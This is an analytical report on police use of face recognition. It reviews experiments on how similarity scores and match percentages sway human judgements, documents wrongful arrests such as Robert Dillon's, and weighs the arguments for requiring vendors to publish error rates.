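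In a later Stirling study, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners 160 pairs of men's faces, of which only 16 were mismatches. They kept mismatches rare to resemble passport control, where few travellers use someone else's document. Participants judged each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the system's output and judged the pair again. Of the participants, 54 saw a similarity score and 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

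The system's help improved accuracy by about the same amount whether participants saw scores or only verdicts, but seeing scores made their confidence better calibrated. Participants who saw scores shifted their answers much further towards the system's when the score was far from the threshold than when it was close. Those who saw only verdicts shifted by about the same amount for every pair, so they became overconfident about pairs with scores near the threshold.

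The verdict group was also readier to answer "match", which made its members more likely to miss an impostor. A third group of 111 people, who had no computer help, was about equally ready to answer "match", so the verdicts were probably not the cause. People come to expect a match when most pairs match. The scores seem to have reduced this tendency, which helps anyone looking for rare mismatches.

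Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always receive information about the similarity score. Their evidence supports this for passport checks, but a police search is a different task. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the threshold was 0.5 and explained the scale beforehand. An officer who sees "535.000" or one star has no such help. The system made no mistakes on the pairs tested, so the study could not show whether a score helps people catch a wrong verdict.

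### Percentages on the Italian police screen

*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent experiment on candidate lists, and it used a copy of the interface of SARI, the Italian police's system. SARI always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million images, ranked by similarity, with a percentage for each. Supervisors sometimes tell officers to disregard the percentages, and the experiment tested whether people can do that.

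In one experiment, 180 untrained participants were divided into nine groups of 20. Each participant looked at a face for five seconds, then searched for it in a list of 50, and could bring the original back to compare them side by side. They did this ten times, and the right person was in five of the lists. Some groups saw no match percentages, some saw them with an explanation, and some were told to ignore them. The layout also varied, showing eight faces, four faces or one face at a time.

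The percentages had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. On average across the layouts, participants answered correctly for 64 per cent of lists without percentages, 58 per cent with them and 59 per cent when told to ignore them. The percentages also did not help people find the right person, even though they were real scores calculated by the software.

With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that percentages are harmless. One set of results looks worrying. When the faces appeared one at a time and the right person was absent, participants wrongly picked someone in 24 per cent of lists without percentages, 44 per cent of lists with them, and 52 per cent when they saw percentages but were told to ignore them. This pattern may be due to chance, because the test of whether the effect of percentages depended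 on the layout fell just short of statistical significance, but it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

### When an algorithm's advice improves accuracy

The case for showing people the software's results is strongest when the software is very accurate. Carragher and Hancock repeated their experiment with one system that was right on 92.9 per cent of pairs and another right on only 54.8 per cent. Half of the groups knew the exact figure in advance, while the others knew only that the system was right on "most" trials.

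| System's accuracy | Did participants know the figure? | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | Yes | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | No | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Yes | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | No | 76.0% | 75.0% |

The accurate system helped participants, and the poor one did little harm. Knowing a system's exact accuracy made no significant difference, which suggests that officers may not use a system better after reading its error rate. Participants may have noticed for themselves when a system was poor, because it made mistakes on pairs they found easy.

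However, people with the accurate system still did worse than the system would have done alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. In another experiment, the researchers had a system make mistakes only on the easiest pairs, which more than 89 per cent of people had judged correctly without help. Participants still often failed to correct those mistakes.

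In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 participants judge 78 pairs of faces each, and recorded their answers before and after they saw the system's answer. The system was right on 72 of the pairs. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent before they saw its answer to 78.9 per cent after.

Participants showed little ability to tell when the system was wrong. They switched to its answer in 16 per cent of cases when it was right and in 18 per cent when it was wrong. Switching still helped them overall, because the system was right 12 times as often as it was wrong. They changed a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and a right answer to its wrong one 138 times.

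If people kept switching at those rates, a system's advice would stop helping if its accuracy fell to about 52 per cent. This is a rough extrapolation, but it fits the finding that the system with 54.8 per cent accuracy gave participants no benefit.

If few of the people police search for are in the database, the top candidate can be right much less often than that, as the earlier estimates for Black women showed. Officers might also find it harder than these participants did to notice that a system was unreliable, because its false candidates are the strangers who look most like the person in the picture. The gains Stirling's participants made with a highly accurate system are therefore a poor guide to police searches of a large database for someone who may not be in it.

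### How little is known about police officers

None of these experiments showed similarity scores to serving police officers, and the professionals who took part were passport staff and fingerprint examiners. Mueller and colleagues call for a study of police and border officers. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) also calls for tests of professionals. It reports that novices trusted the system more after using it, so officers who use one every week might trust it more than first-time participants do.

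Officers may also be more careful than volunteers, since a mistake has consequences for them and for the person they name. Some evidence suggests that professional face examiners require more resemblance than novices before they declare a match. But many people who run police searches are not face examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Experiments on the public may be a reasonable guide to how users like these behave.

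Field observation of live recognition is scarce too. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments in 2018 and 2019. Of 42 alerts, operators rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough for officers to stop the person. Officers lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Human review screened out some alerts, but most of those it passed were wrong. The force has since changed its software, and the figures do not show whether a score influenced anyone's decision.

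The time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues is a partial substitute, because live operators also have to decide quickly. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. With 2 seconds, people changed their answers more often and gained more from the system's help than with 10. They did not accept significantly more of the system's mistakes, but it made only two in each condition, too few to rule out a difference.

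### Hiding, delaying and explaining scores

The most cautious remedy Stewart and Kukucka discuss is to hide scores and personal details from the operator and shuffle the candidates. Some fingerprint examiners have proposed the same for their own searches. Shuffling should stop people from favouring whoever comes first, but it also removes useful information. Mueller's participants used scores sensibly, and in the earlier comparison of eyewitnesses with FaceNet, the software's closest matches were the most reliable. An operator with 200 shuffled candidates would have to give the least similar face as much attention as the most similar one. An agency could avoid some of these problems by using scores to choose a short list and hiding them only from the person who judges the faces.

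Hiding scores also doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that people often make mistakes when they compare faces. White's participants saw the faces in random order, and most still got about half of the lists wrong.

Another option is to reveal the score only after the operator has recorded a judgement. The operator could then change the judgement, and the software would keep both. This follows a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which forensic scientists developed to limit the influence of information that is relevant but could bias an examiner. In the experiments by Mueller and Hua, participants gave a first answer before seeing the system's output and still benefited from it, so delaying the score need not make it useless.

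Having people decide before they see the score does not stop bad advice from swaying them either. In Hua's experiment, all 138 harmful switches came after people had committed to the right answer. Stewart and Kukucka accept that the procedure may not prevent bias, but recommend it because the record would make bias visible. A reviewer could see that an operator had rejected a face, learned that it scored 98 and then accepted it. None of these experiments directly compared showing scores before and after people decide, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

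Recording a person's first judgement also allows it to be combined with the algorithm's. Carragher and Hancock describe earlier research in which a computer took a weighted average of separate judgements by people and algorithms, and the result could be more accurate than either alone. That works only if the person decides before seeing the algorithm's answer. For the same reason, Stewart and Kukucka want a second examiner to check each match without knowing what the first one decided.

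Training and instructions have worked less well. Telling people how accurate the system was made no significant difference at Stirling, and telling them to ignore the percentages did not help in Italy. Hua and colleagues note that participants in the experiments by Fysh and Bindemann followed the labels even when told to ignore them. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of training in face comparison as small and inconsistent. They also cite a mock crime scene study in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as students.

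Practice may help more if people learn whether their answers were right, but police often never find out. White and colleagues suggest testing staff and selecting those who are good at the task, since ability varies widely between people and is stable over time. Selecting staff this way would probably improve accuracy more cheaply than a general course, although a talented operator can still be biased.

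Showing faces one at a time, a practice borrowed from eyewitness line-ups, may not suit candidate lists. Stewart and Kukucka recommend it so that operators do not simply choose the best match in the group. But Naser and colleagues found that 67 per cent of answers were correct when participants saw eight faces at once, compared with 57 per cent when they saw one. Line-ups may differ because witnesses rely on memory, whereas operators can look at the probe image as often as they like.

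Another idea from line-ups seems more promising. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as similar-looking people who died before it. An operator who picked one of these faces would be wrong, so over many searches the agency could estimate how often its staff choose an innocent person when working with the pictures and software they actually use.

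## How match figures are used in investigations, warrants and trials

The wording of a face search result often becomes more certain as it passes from the operator to the investigator and then to a judge or jury. The most detailed public example is the arrest of Robert Dillon, the Florida man whose "93% match" appeared earlier. His ACLU lawyers describe the investigation almost day by day in the amended complaint they filed in July 2026. A complaint gives only one side's account, but this one quotes many police documents. The lawyers use the phrase "upon information and belief" for claims they believe but cannot yet prove.

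### From a photograph of a screen to an arrest

On the night of 2 November 2023, a girl under 12 told police that a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach had repeatedly asked her to leave with him. The next morning an officer watched the restaurant's security footage and attached two mobile phone photographs to a report. The ACLU believes these photographs showed the footage on a computer screen, and that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office later used them as the probe images for a face recognition search. If so, photographing the screen would have added glare and distorted the colours of a face that was already in shadow and at an angle to the camera.

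The officer leading the investigation circulated the pictures to nearby agencies, and on 15 December a sergeant at the sheriff's office replied with Dillon's name. The officer phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon recalls saying that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He recalls that the officer answered, "I'm convinced it's you."

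In January 2024 the officer requested a photo line-up and a search of licence plate records. The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from the line-up, but plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the day before or after. The case file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July the officer applied for a warrant and left out much of what the investigation had found.

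| What the officer knew, according to the complaint | What the warrant application contained |
|---|---|
| The sergeant had reported "a 93% match" without mentioning other candidates or their scores | The same figure, with no other candidates or scores |
| The probe images were dark and had a low resolution | Nothing about image quality |
| The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Neither fact |
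| Dillon had denied ever visiting the town and described his scar | Nothing about the phone call |
| Plate readers had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in the county | Nothing about the plate search |
| The department's policy treated face search results as leads only | Nothing about the policy |

The complaint alleges the first two entries in the left-hand column partly on information and belief. It bases most of the others on police records and the phone call on Dillon's memory.

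To sign an arrest warrant, an American judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Courts have not set a percentage for this. For the reasons given earlier, "93%" was not the chance that police had the right man, but the judge could not have learned this from the application. A judge who took it as that chance would probably think it was more than enough for probable cause.

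The most important omission was probably the conflict between the suspect being a regular customer at the restaurant and Dillon living five hours away. Anyone could see this problem without understanding face recognition. The plate search was weaker evidence in Dillon's favour, because a driver can borrow a car or miss the cameras.

A deputy arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August 2024, in front of his wife. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) includes video of the arrest. According to the complaint, the deputy told Dillon, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged his truck to pay for bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later, but clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year.

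### Why the line-up was not independent confirmation

The warrant application also stated that the manager had picked "the same subject" the sergeant had found with face recognition. A judge could easily take this to mean that two separate methods had identified the same man.

A face search match and a witness's later identification of the same person are not independent evidence. When a face search finds the wrong person, that person usually looks like the culprit. Police then show the witness this look-alike beside five fillers chosen to resemble the look-alike, so the fillers tend to resemble the culprit less than the look-alike does. The witness may therefore pick the wrong person for the same reason the software did.

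The results for unclear videos in the experiment by Kleider-Offutt and colleagues show roughly how much this weakens a line-up. Participants picked the guilty suspect 24 per cent of the time and the innocent look-alike 28 per cent. The likelihood ratio for being picked was 24 ÷ 28, or about 0.9, so a pick was no evidence of guilt. If the innocent suspect had looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did, and half the participants had still picked someone, only about 8 per cent would have picked the innocent suspect. The likelihood ratio would then have been about 3.

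Unlike those participants, the manager at the McDonald's had seen the suspect several times before, and people are much better at recognising faces they know. The ACLU objects that she was busy that night and did not see everything the man did, but she only had to recognise him. Still, more than two months had passed when she wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The officer who ran the line-up had also shown her the six photographs one at a time and then all together, although the warrant application described the procedure as "sequential". Seeing the photographs together makes it easier to choose whichever face is closest to the one remembered.

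Independent confirmation required evidence other than the suspect's appearance. The ACLU believes the man ordered through an app or website, which would have left a payment record, a phone number or an email address. Police could have traced those details or checked the location of Dillon's phone, but according to the complaint, they apparently did neither. They also seem not to have looked for older footage of the regular customer, which might have given them a better probe image.

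Each of the agencies involved has publicly placed responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision to proceed with a warrant was "solely" the State Attorney's Office's. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose sergeant had sent the 93 per cent figure, said that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the FACES database, said that results "are never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer had been wrong to find probable cause from a face search alone.

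The officer could reply that the application also included the manager's identification. The case may therefore depend on how much a line-up adds to the evidence when police build it around a face search. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the original lawsuit also named the Pinellas sheriff's office as a defendant. The amended complaint names only the city, the two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff. Dillon is seeking damages and policy changes.

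### How officers describe a result

Before Dillon's case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had already faced a dispute over a face search. In 2015, FACES gave Willie Lynch a single star. The complaint in Dillon's case describes that rating as low confidence, although the analyst did not know the maximum number of stars. She sent the officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit.

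Those officers had bought the drugs themselves, so they were witnesses as well as investigators. They received one face, with a recommendation and a criminal record attached, instead of a line-up. A criminal record also influenced people's choices in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. A low rating offers little protection if the person who sees it passes on only a name.

The same office's search for a car thief led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson in March 2026. According to the complaint, Richardson was one of several candidates, and the office described the result as an "85% match". Its only other step was to show the victim a line-up. Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. He spent nearly three months in jail, and lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children, before prosecutors dropped the charges.

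Officers can also overstate results from search tools that show no score, such as an early version of Clearview AI's app. After a killing in Cleveland, Ohio, in February 2024, police obtained footage from a nearby convenience store of someone who fitted the suspect's description. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*, they sent it to a state intelligence group, which searched for the face with Clearview. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026) quotes testimony that the search returned "multiple photos of multiple people". In the application for a search warrant, the detective wrote only that police had "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert from the "Fusion center", an office that shares intelligence among agencies, and did not mention face recognition.

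That wording also obscured the uncertainty about whether the person in the picture was the killer. The picture showed a customer in a shop, not the killing, so the judge could have learned only who the customer was, even from a perfect match and its score. If there was an 80 per cent chance that the match was right and a 50 per cent chance that the customer was the killer, the chance that Tolbert was the killer would be 40 per cent before any other evidence.

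The most extreme figure came from a casino in Reno, Nevada, whose system flagged Jason Killinger as a "100% match" for a banned guest. Police arrested him, but he was not the guest, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. A score of 100 per cent may mean only that the result reached the top of the vendor's scale. Killinger sued the arresting officer, and a federal judge later allowed him to add the city as a defendant. He alleges that Reno failed to train its officers to use such systems.

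Private businesses can also turn a possible match into an identification before police see it. In 2019 someone used a SunTrust customer's identity to withdraw money from the customer's account. The bank's investigator wrote to a detective in Montgomery County, Maryland, that a fraud alert had "suggested, using facial recognition software", that the culprit was Kimberlee Williams. In the next sentence, quoted in a letter from the ACLU (2026) to the county's police, the investigator wrote that comparing arrest photographs with pictures from the bank "resulted in the identification of Williams". This comparison could mislead in the same way as a line-up, because the software had already picked Williams for her resemblance to the culprit. Police arrested Williams in Oklahoma in June 2021. According to ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, she spent six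 months in jail, and the police had not told the court about the face search.

### "Investigative lead only" policies in practice

Most of these departments had probably at least seen a warning against what their officers did. Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls face search results "strictly investigative leads". Clearview's standard report carries a similar warning and adds that the results are not intended as admissible evidence, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026). NACDL writes that the Cleveland detective had received that warning.

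Such warnings fail partly because they state what a result is not, but not what officers need before acting on it. The Jacksonville Beach policy requires officers to rely on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search. It does not define such a determination, so an officer could sincerely believe that a line-up counts as one. According to the complaint, the policy also sets no standard for probe images, does not require a supervisor to check the warrant application, and does not tell officers what to disclose to the judge. It covers only results from FACES, while the officer's notes in Dillon's case refer to an unnamed "facial recognition program".

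Another weak point is the handover of results between agencies. The ACLU believes that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had no written rules on what to tell other departments when it ran searches for them. Such searches are common. Hoodline cites a local television station's count of 975 searches for some 158 Ohio police departments over about six months, an average of about six per department. Many of the investigators who receive these results have therefore probably had little practice interpreting them.

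Police can also use handovers to avoid local rules. The Marshall Project (2025) cites reporting that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, got around restrictions on face recognition by asking other agencies to run searches for them. An agency that cannot legally run the search itself is unlikely to have detailed rules for using the result.

Miami's policy is more specific because it names the kind of evidence an officer has to find. Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief there, told the US Senate that the department treats matches as tips, limits who can run searches, and follows up with police work that produces evidence a court can accept (Aguilar, 2024, *Questions for the Record*). He was describing his own department's practice, and his account doesn't show whether officers comply.

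The known failures are also a biased sample. When an officer checks a lead, finds that the person was 300 miles away and drops it, there is no arrest or lawsuit, so nobody outside the department is likely to hear about it. The known cases show that a "leads only" rule can fail badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### What the defence can see

A prosecutor who treats a face search as a lead may never present it at trial. The jury then hears from the witness who picked the defendant out of a line-up, but not about the search that put the defendant in it. The rules for disclosing evidence determine whether the defence can obtain the candidate list, the scores and the probe image.

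Lynch asked for the other photographs FACES had returned. Prosecutors in the United States must disclose evidence that favours the defendant if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. Florida's First District Court of Appeal ruled against Lynch in 2018. It reasoned that he could not show that the other people resembled him, or therefore that their photographs would have supported his argument that one of them was the culprit. The jury had also compared the officers' photograph of the dealer with Lynch himself.

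The comparison in court was real evidence, and nobody has proved that Lynch was innocent. But he could hardly show what the photographs looked like without seeing them. The difference between one star and no stars might have reflected a wide or a narrow gap in the underlying scores, and his lawyers had no way to find out which without those scores.

In *State v. Arteaga*, New Jersey's Appellate Division took nearly the opposite view in June 2023. New York police had searched for a face from security footage of a shop robbery and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out of a line-up. The court ruled that the defence was entitled to information about the search, including the software's error rates, the original and edited probe images, the other candidates and their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. It reasoned that nobody could tell whether this material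 would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen it.

The New Jersey approach makes more sense for face searches. If Arteaga had scored 93 and two other men 92, his lawyers could have argued that the software had barely distinguished the three, and asked whether police had investigated the other two. If the next candidate had scored 60, the list would have helped the prosecution instead, but a defendant cannot know which side the list helps before seeing it.

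Disclosure alone is not enough, because a defence lawyer who receives a score also needs error rates for that version of the software on pictures of similar quality, and these often do not exist. Even with those rates, a jury may need help understanding the numbers. Fan (2025), a law review article on identifications from large databases, proposes notice and disclosure before trial, and expert witnesses to explain to juries how such identifications go wrong. An expert would be useful mainly where the jury learns of the search. If the prosecution relies only on a witness, the defence would have to raise the search itself, and risk telling the jury that a computer also picked its client.

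### What judges have said about warrants

When an officer knowingly or recklessly misleads a judge in a warrant application, American courts remove the false statements, add the missing facts and ask whether the corrected application would still show probable cause. The omissions in Dillon's case therefore matter more than the figure itself. An honest application could have included "93%" if it had also explained what the number meant and disclosed that the suspect was a regular customer hundreds of miles from Dillon's home.

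In Tolbert's case, the trial judge excluded the evidence police obtained through the warrant, and the state appealed. In April 2026 the ACLU and NACDL filed a brief supporting Tolbert. They argue that the judge who signed the warrant would have seen that it lacked probable cause if the detective had disclosed the face search. The phrase "received an identification" is a problem for the prosecution because it suggests that a witness had seen the killer.

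In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer had relied solely on a face recognition match. On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case, writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

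Meredith also found "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he had settled on Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith refused at this stage to grant him qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. The refusal matters for other police departments because officers often defeat lawsuits over new technology by arguing that no earlier case had established that their conduct was unlawful.

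The ruling has limits. A judge assumes at this stage of a lawsuit that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. Other federal judges may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. Most importantly, the ruling concerns a match with no corroboration. Police in Jacksonville Beach had a witness who said she was certain, and a court could decide that her identification counted as corroboration even though the search led to it.

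According to the complaint in Dillon's case, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up in more than half of the known wrongful arrests. A rule that only requires "some corroboration" would therefore not have prevented many of them. The rule would prevent more mistakes if it required evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face, such as a phone record, a fingerprint or a purchase.

### Counting wrongful arrests

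The ACLU has the most widely cited count of Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a face search. In April 2026 the ACLU of Georgia called Kimberlee Williams the fourteenth. In June the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest* put the number at 15, and the complaint repeated it in July. Other counts are less exact, such as the "over a dozen" in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

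The complaint names 13 people apart from Dillon and Lynch, and gives the dates when police arrested them and when their cases became public.

| Person | Place of the investigation | Arrest | Public report | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 22 |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 12 |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | June 2020 | 5 |
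| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 |
| Christopher Gatlin | St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland | March 2022 | February 2023 | 11 |
| Randal Quran Reid | Louisiana | November 2022 | January 2023 | 2 |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | 6 |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 |
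| Trevis Williams | New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 |
| Beau Burgess | Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville | March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 |

Dillon brings the count to 14, so one of the 15 is missing from the document. Osorio, Killinger and Harvey Murphy are not on the list. Fan describes how a company's face recognition program wrongly matched Murphy with an armed robber. Adding these three would give at least 17. Killinger's and Murphy's cases began with private searches, but so did Kimberlee Williams's, which is on the list. It is not clear why the ACLU left the three out. It may have applied a stricter test of police reliance, or it may not have known about every case.

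The count also probably misses some arrests from 2025 and 2026, because half of the cases in the table took eight months or more to become public, and one took almost five years. In September 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported what appears to be another case. Jacksonville officers had wrongly arrested a 38-year-old man, whom the article calls "Nick", and a court had separated him from his daughter.

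Other cases may never become public, because warrant applications often omit the face search, as Garvie found, and because an innocent person may plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. Most of the people in the table had an alibi, a lawyer or a reporter's attention, and the case of someone without these would be harder to find.

The United States has no national record of face searches, so the number behind these arrests is unknown. At least 196 agencies had access to FACES alone in 2022. Without a total, nobody can prove whether the 15 arrests are part of a much larger problem or a tiny number among perhaps millions of searches. Even a total would not settle the question, because most searches probably lead to no arrest, and a low error rate per search could coexist with a high one among the people police arrest. The useful figure would be the share of arrests after a face search in which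 police had the wrong person. To calculate it, agencies would have to record the search, the arrest and the outcome together.

### The British inspection

Britain comes closer to having a count of searches. In its summary of *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID*, the Home Office explains that it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine retrospective face recognition after tests had shown bias in the national algorithm. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, puts the number of searches at 291,341, about a year's worth at the official rate of more than 25,000 a month.

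The inspectors found that in a small number of cases officers "relied too heavily" on results and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny. This weakens the claim that trained operators and second checks reliably catch mistakes. It does not directly contradict what police forces had reported before the inspection, that searches of the national database had led to no wrongful arrests, because inappropriate action could mean a visit or an interview. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so searches included some people who should not have been there.

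Records of the checks matter particularly in Britain, where police can often arrest someone on reasonable suspicion without a warrant, and so may not have to explain a match in writing to anyone outside the force before the arrest. CaraComp, which has a commercial interest in the subject, recommends that police write down their checks for others to review, including whether a second trained person agreed and what else links the suspect to the scene. The advice is sensible, because a reviewer who finds only the word "match" in a file cannot tell whether the operator spent an hour comparing two faces or accepted the first face on the list.

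## The arguments for and against requiring publication

The officers, judges and defence lawyers in the previous section had to weigh a match without knowing how often such matches were wrong. The case for making vendors publish that information has four premises:

1. Officers, judges and defendants cannot weigh a result without knowing how often such results are wrong.
2. Vendors hold figures that are valid for police use, or can produce them.
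3. People who receive the figures will make better decisions.
4. The gain exceeds the cost.

A publication requirement could cover similarity scores, thresholds, error rates from tests or calibrated probabilities. An argument's premises may be true of some of these figures but not others, so a good argument for publishing error rates may be a poor one for printing a score beside every face.

### Positions of vendors, police and campaigners

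Vendors and police chiefs already support publishing some test results. The Security Industry Association (SIA), in *Principles for the Responsible and Effective Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), advises governments to base purchases on reported results from government testers such as NIST. SIA is an American trade association whose members include NEC, Clearview AI and Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *NY, UK politicians demand reform of biometric facial recognition use*. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, in *FRT in Modern Policing* (2021), expects vendors to submit their products to objective tests and disclose the results.

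SIA and the police chiefs disagree with campaigners and researchers mainly about whether publication should be compulsory. SIA calls prescriptive legislation one of the "least flexible ways" to govern the technology, and the police chiefs offer their recommendations as guidance. Brookings' *Mandating fairness and accuracy assessments for law enforcement facial recognition systems* proposes barring vendors from selling a system to police until NIST has tested it and published the results. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a US National Academies study sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, recommends requiring police forces that receive federal grants to provide verified test results from NIST or a comparable tester.

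Civil liberties groups want more than laboratory results. The Center for Democracy and Technology argues in *Transparency and Policy Recommendations for Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2024) that testers should use pictures like those from crime scenes and try every threshold police plan to use. It also wants defendants to learn which software police used, how accurate it was, what threshold they set and whether they investigated the other candidates. The Policing Project wants public tests of the software and its operators together. The ACLU opposes laws that let police use any system with a high enough score, and supports a federal moratorium on using the technology for law and immigration enforcement.

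Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) took no side in *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a report from the think tank RAND. They interviewed 19 people from police forces, vendors, civil rights groups and research or oversight bodies. They made no specific policy recommendations because they expected the evidence to keep changing.

### Two officers and the same wrong candidate

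Suppose two officers in different cities are looking for the same robber, and face searches return the same innocent man to both. The first officer sees "93%", while the second sees "one of 40 candidates; in tests, searches like this named a wrong person 7 times in 100". These figures are invented.

The first officer can reasonably conclude only that the software scored the two faces as similar, on a scale the vendor chose. Without the other candidates' scores, the officer cannot even tell whether this man was the closest match.

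The second officer can reasonably infer more. At most one of the 40 candidates can be the robber, so the search listed at least 39 people who were not the robber. The officer also knows that people using the system in tests sometimes named the wrong person, and that this could have happened here too.

However, the second officer might subtract 7 from 100 and conclude that this man is 93 per cent likely to be the robber, the same mistake the first officer might make. Whether the subtraction is valid depends on what the "7 times in 100" is a share of.

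| What the "7 in 100" counts | Other assumptions | Chance that a named person is the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names, as a share of all names given | None | 93% |
| Searches that named a wrong person, as a share of all searches | Another 13 in 100 named the right person and 80 named nobody | 65% |
| Searches that named a wrong person, as a share of searches for people not in the database | One search in 5 is for someone in the database | 76% |
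| The same | One search in 50 is for someone in the database | 21% |

The last two rows are also calculated on the assumption that a search for someone in the database returns the right person 90 per cent of the time and no match the rest of the time.

A better message would be, "Of 100 test searches like this, 13 named the right person, 7 named a wrong person and 80 named nobody." The officer could then see that 7 of the 20 names were wrong. These figures would be a fair guide only if the tests used pictures, a database and operators similar to those in the officer's own searches, and the person was in the database about as often.

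The officer can't tell from either message that the man is innocent, but the second gives the officer a better reason to look for evidence that would show it, such as a phone record or an alibi. The first premise is therefore sound for error rates, provided that the tester states what each rate is a percentage of. A calibrated probability would meet the need more directly, if anyone could produce one.

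The premise only weakly supports publishing scores or thresholds alone, because neither shows how often results are wrong. A threshold is useful mainly with error rates, and a score is useful mainly with the other candidates' scores.

### Whether a lead needs weighing

Police could object that they treat a match only as a lead, so nobody needs to know its error rate. Some officers whom Peterson and colleagues interviewed argued that a source of leads need not be admissible in court, or even disclosed to the defence. The Major Cities Chiefs Association argues that a database search cannot produce a "false match" that is wholly the system's fault, because a human reviewer decides whether there is a match.

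In *Key Facts About Face Recognition for Policymaking*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog, rejects the first argument. A wrong lead can cause harm even if it never reaches court, because police may stop, search or question the person it points to. It can also contaminate later evidence. In one case POGO describes, New York officers allegedly texted a witness a single photograph of the man the software had suggested and asked, "Is this the guy…?"

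An officer has to decide what a lead justifies. Checking public records does almost no harm to an innocent person, but a visit to their home or workplace may do a great deal, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for a visit. The error rate helps the officer judge how strong the match is.

The police chiefs are right that the reviewer shares responsibility for a mistake, but their argument is a reason to measure how often the software and the reviewer make mistakes together. They also recommend disclosing the documented results of a search to the defence, so they do not use the "lead only" rule to justify secrecy in court.

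### Laboratory figures and local use

Vendors can easily provide scores, and police agencies can provide their thresholds, but error rates that are valid for police use are harder to find.

NIST runs the best-known tests, but Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project told the US Commission on Civil Rights in March 2024 that they were not enough, because no public, independent test covered face recognition as police use it in criminal investigations (Kinsey 2024, *Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). She compared testing the algorithm alone to testing a Formula 1 car's engine without the car, the driver or the track.

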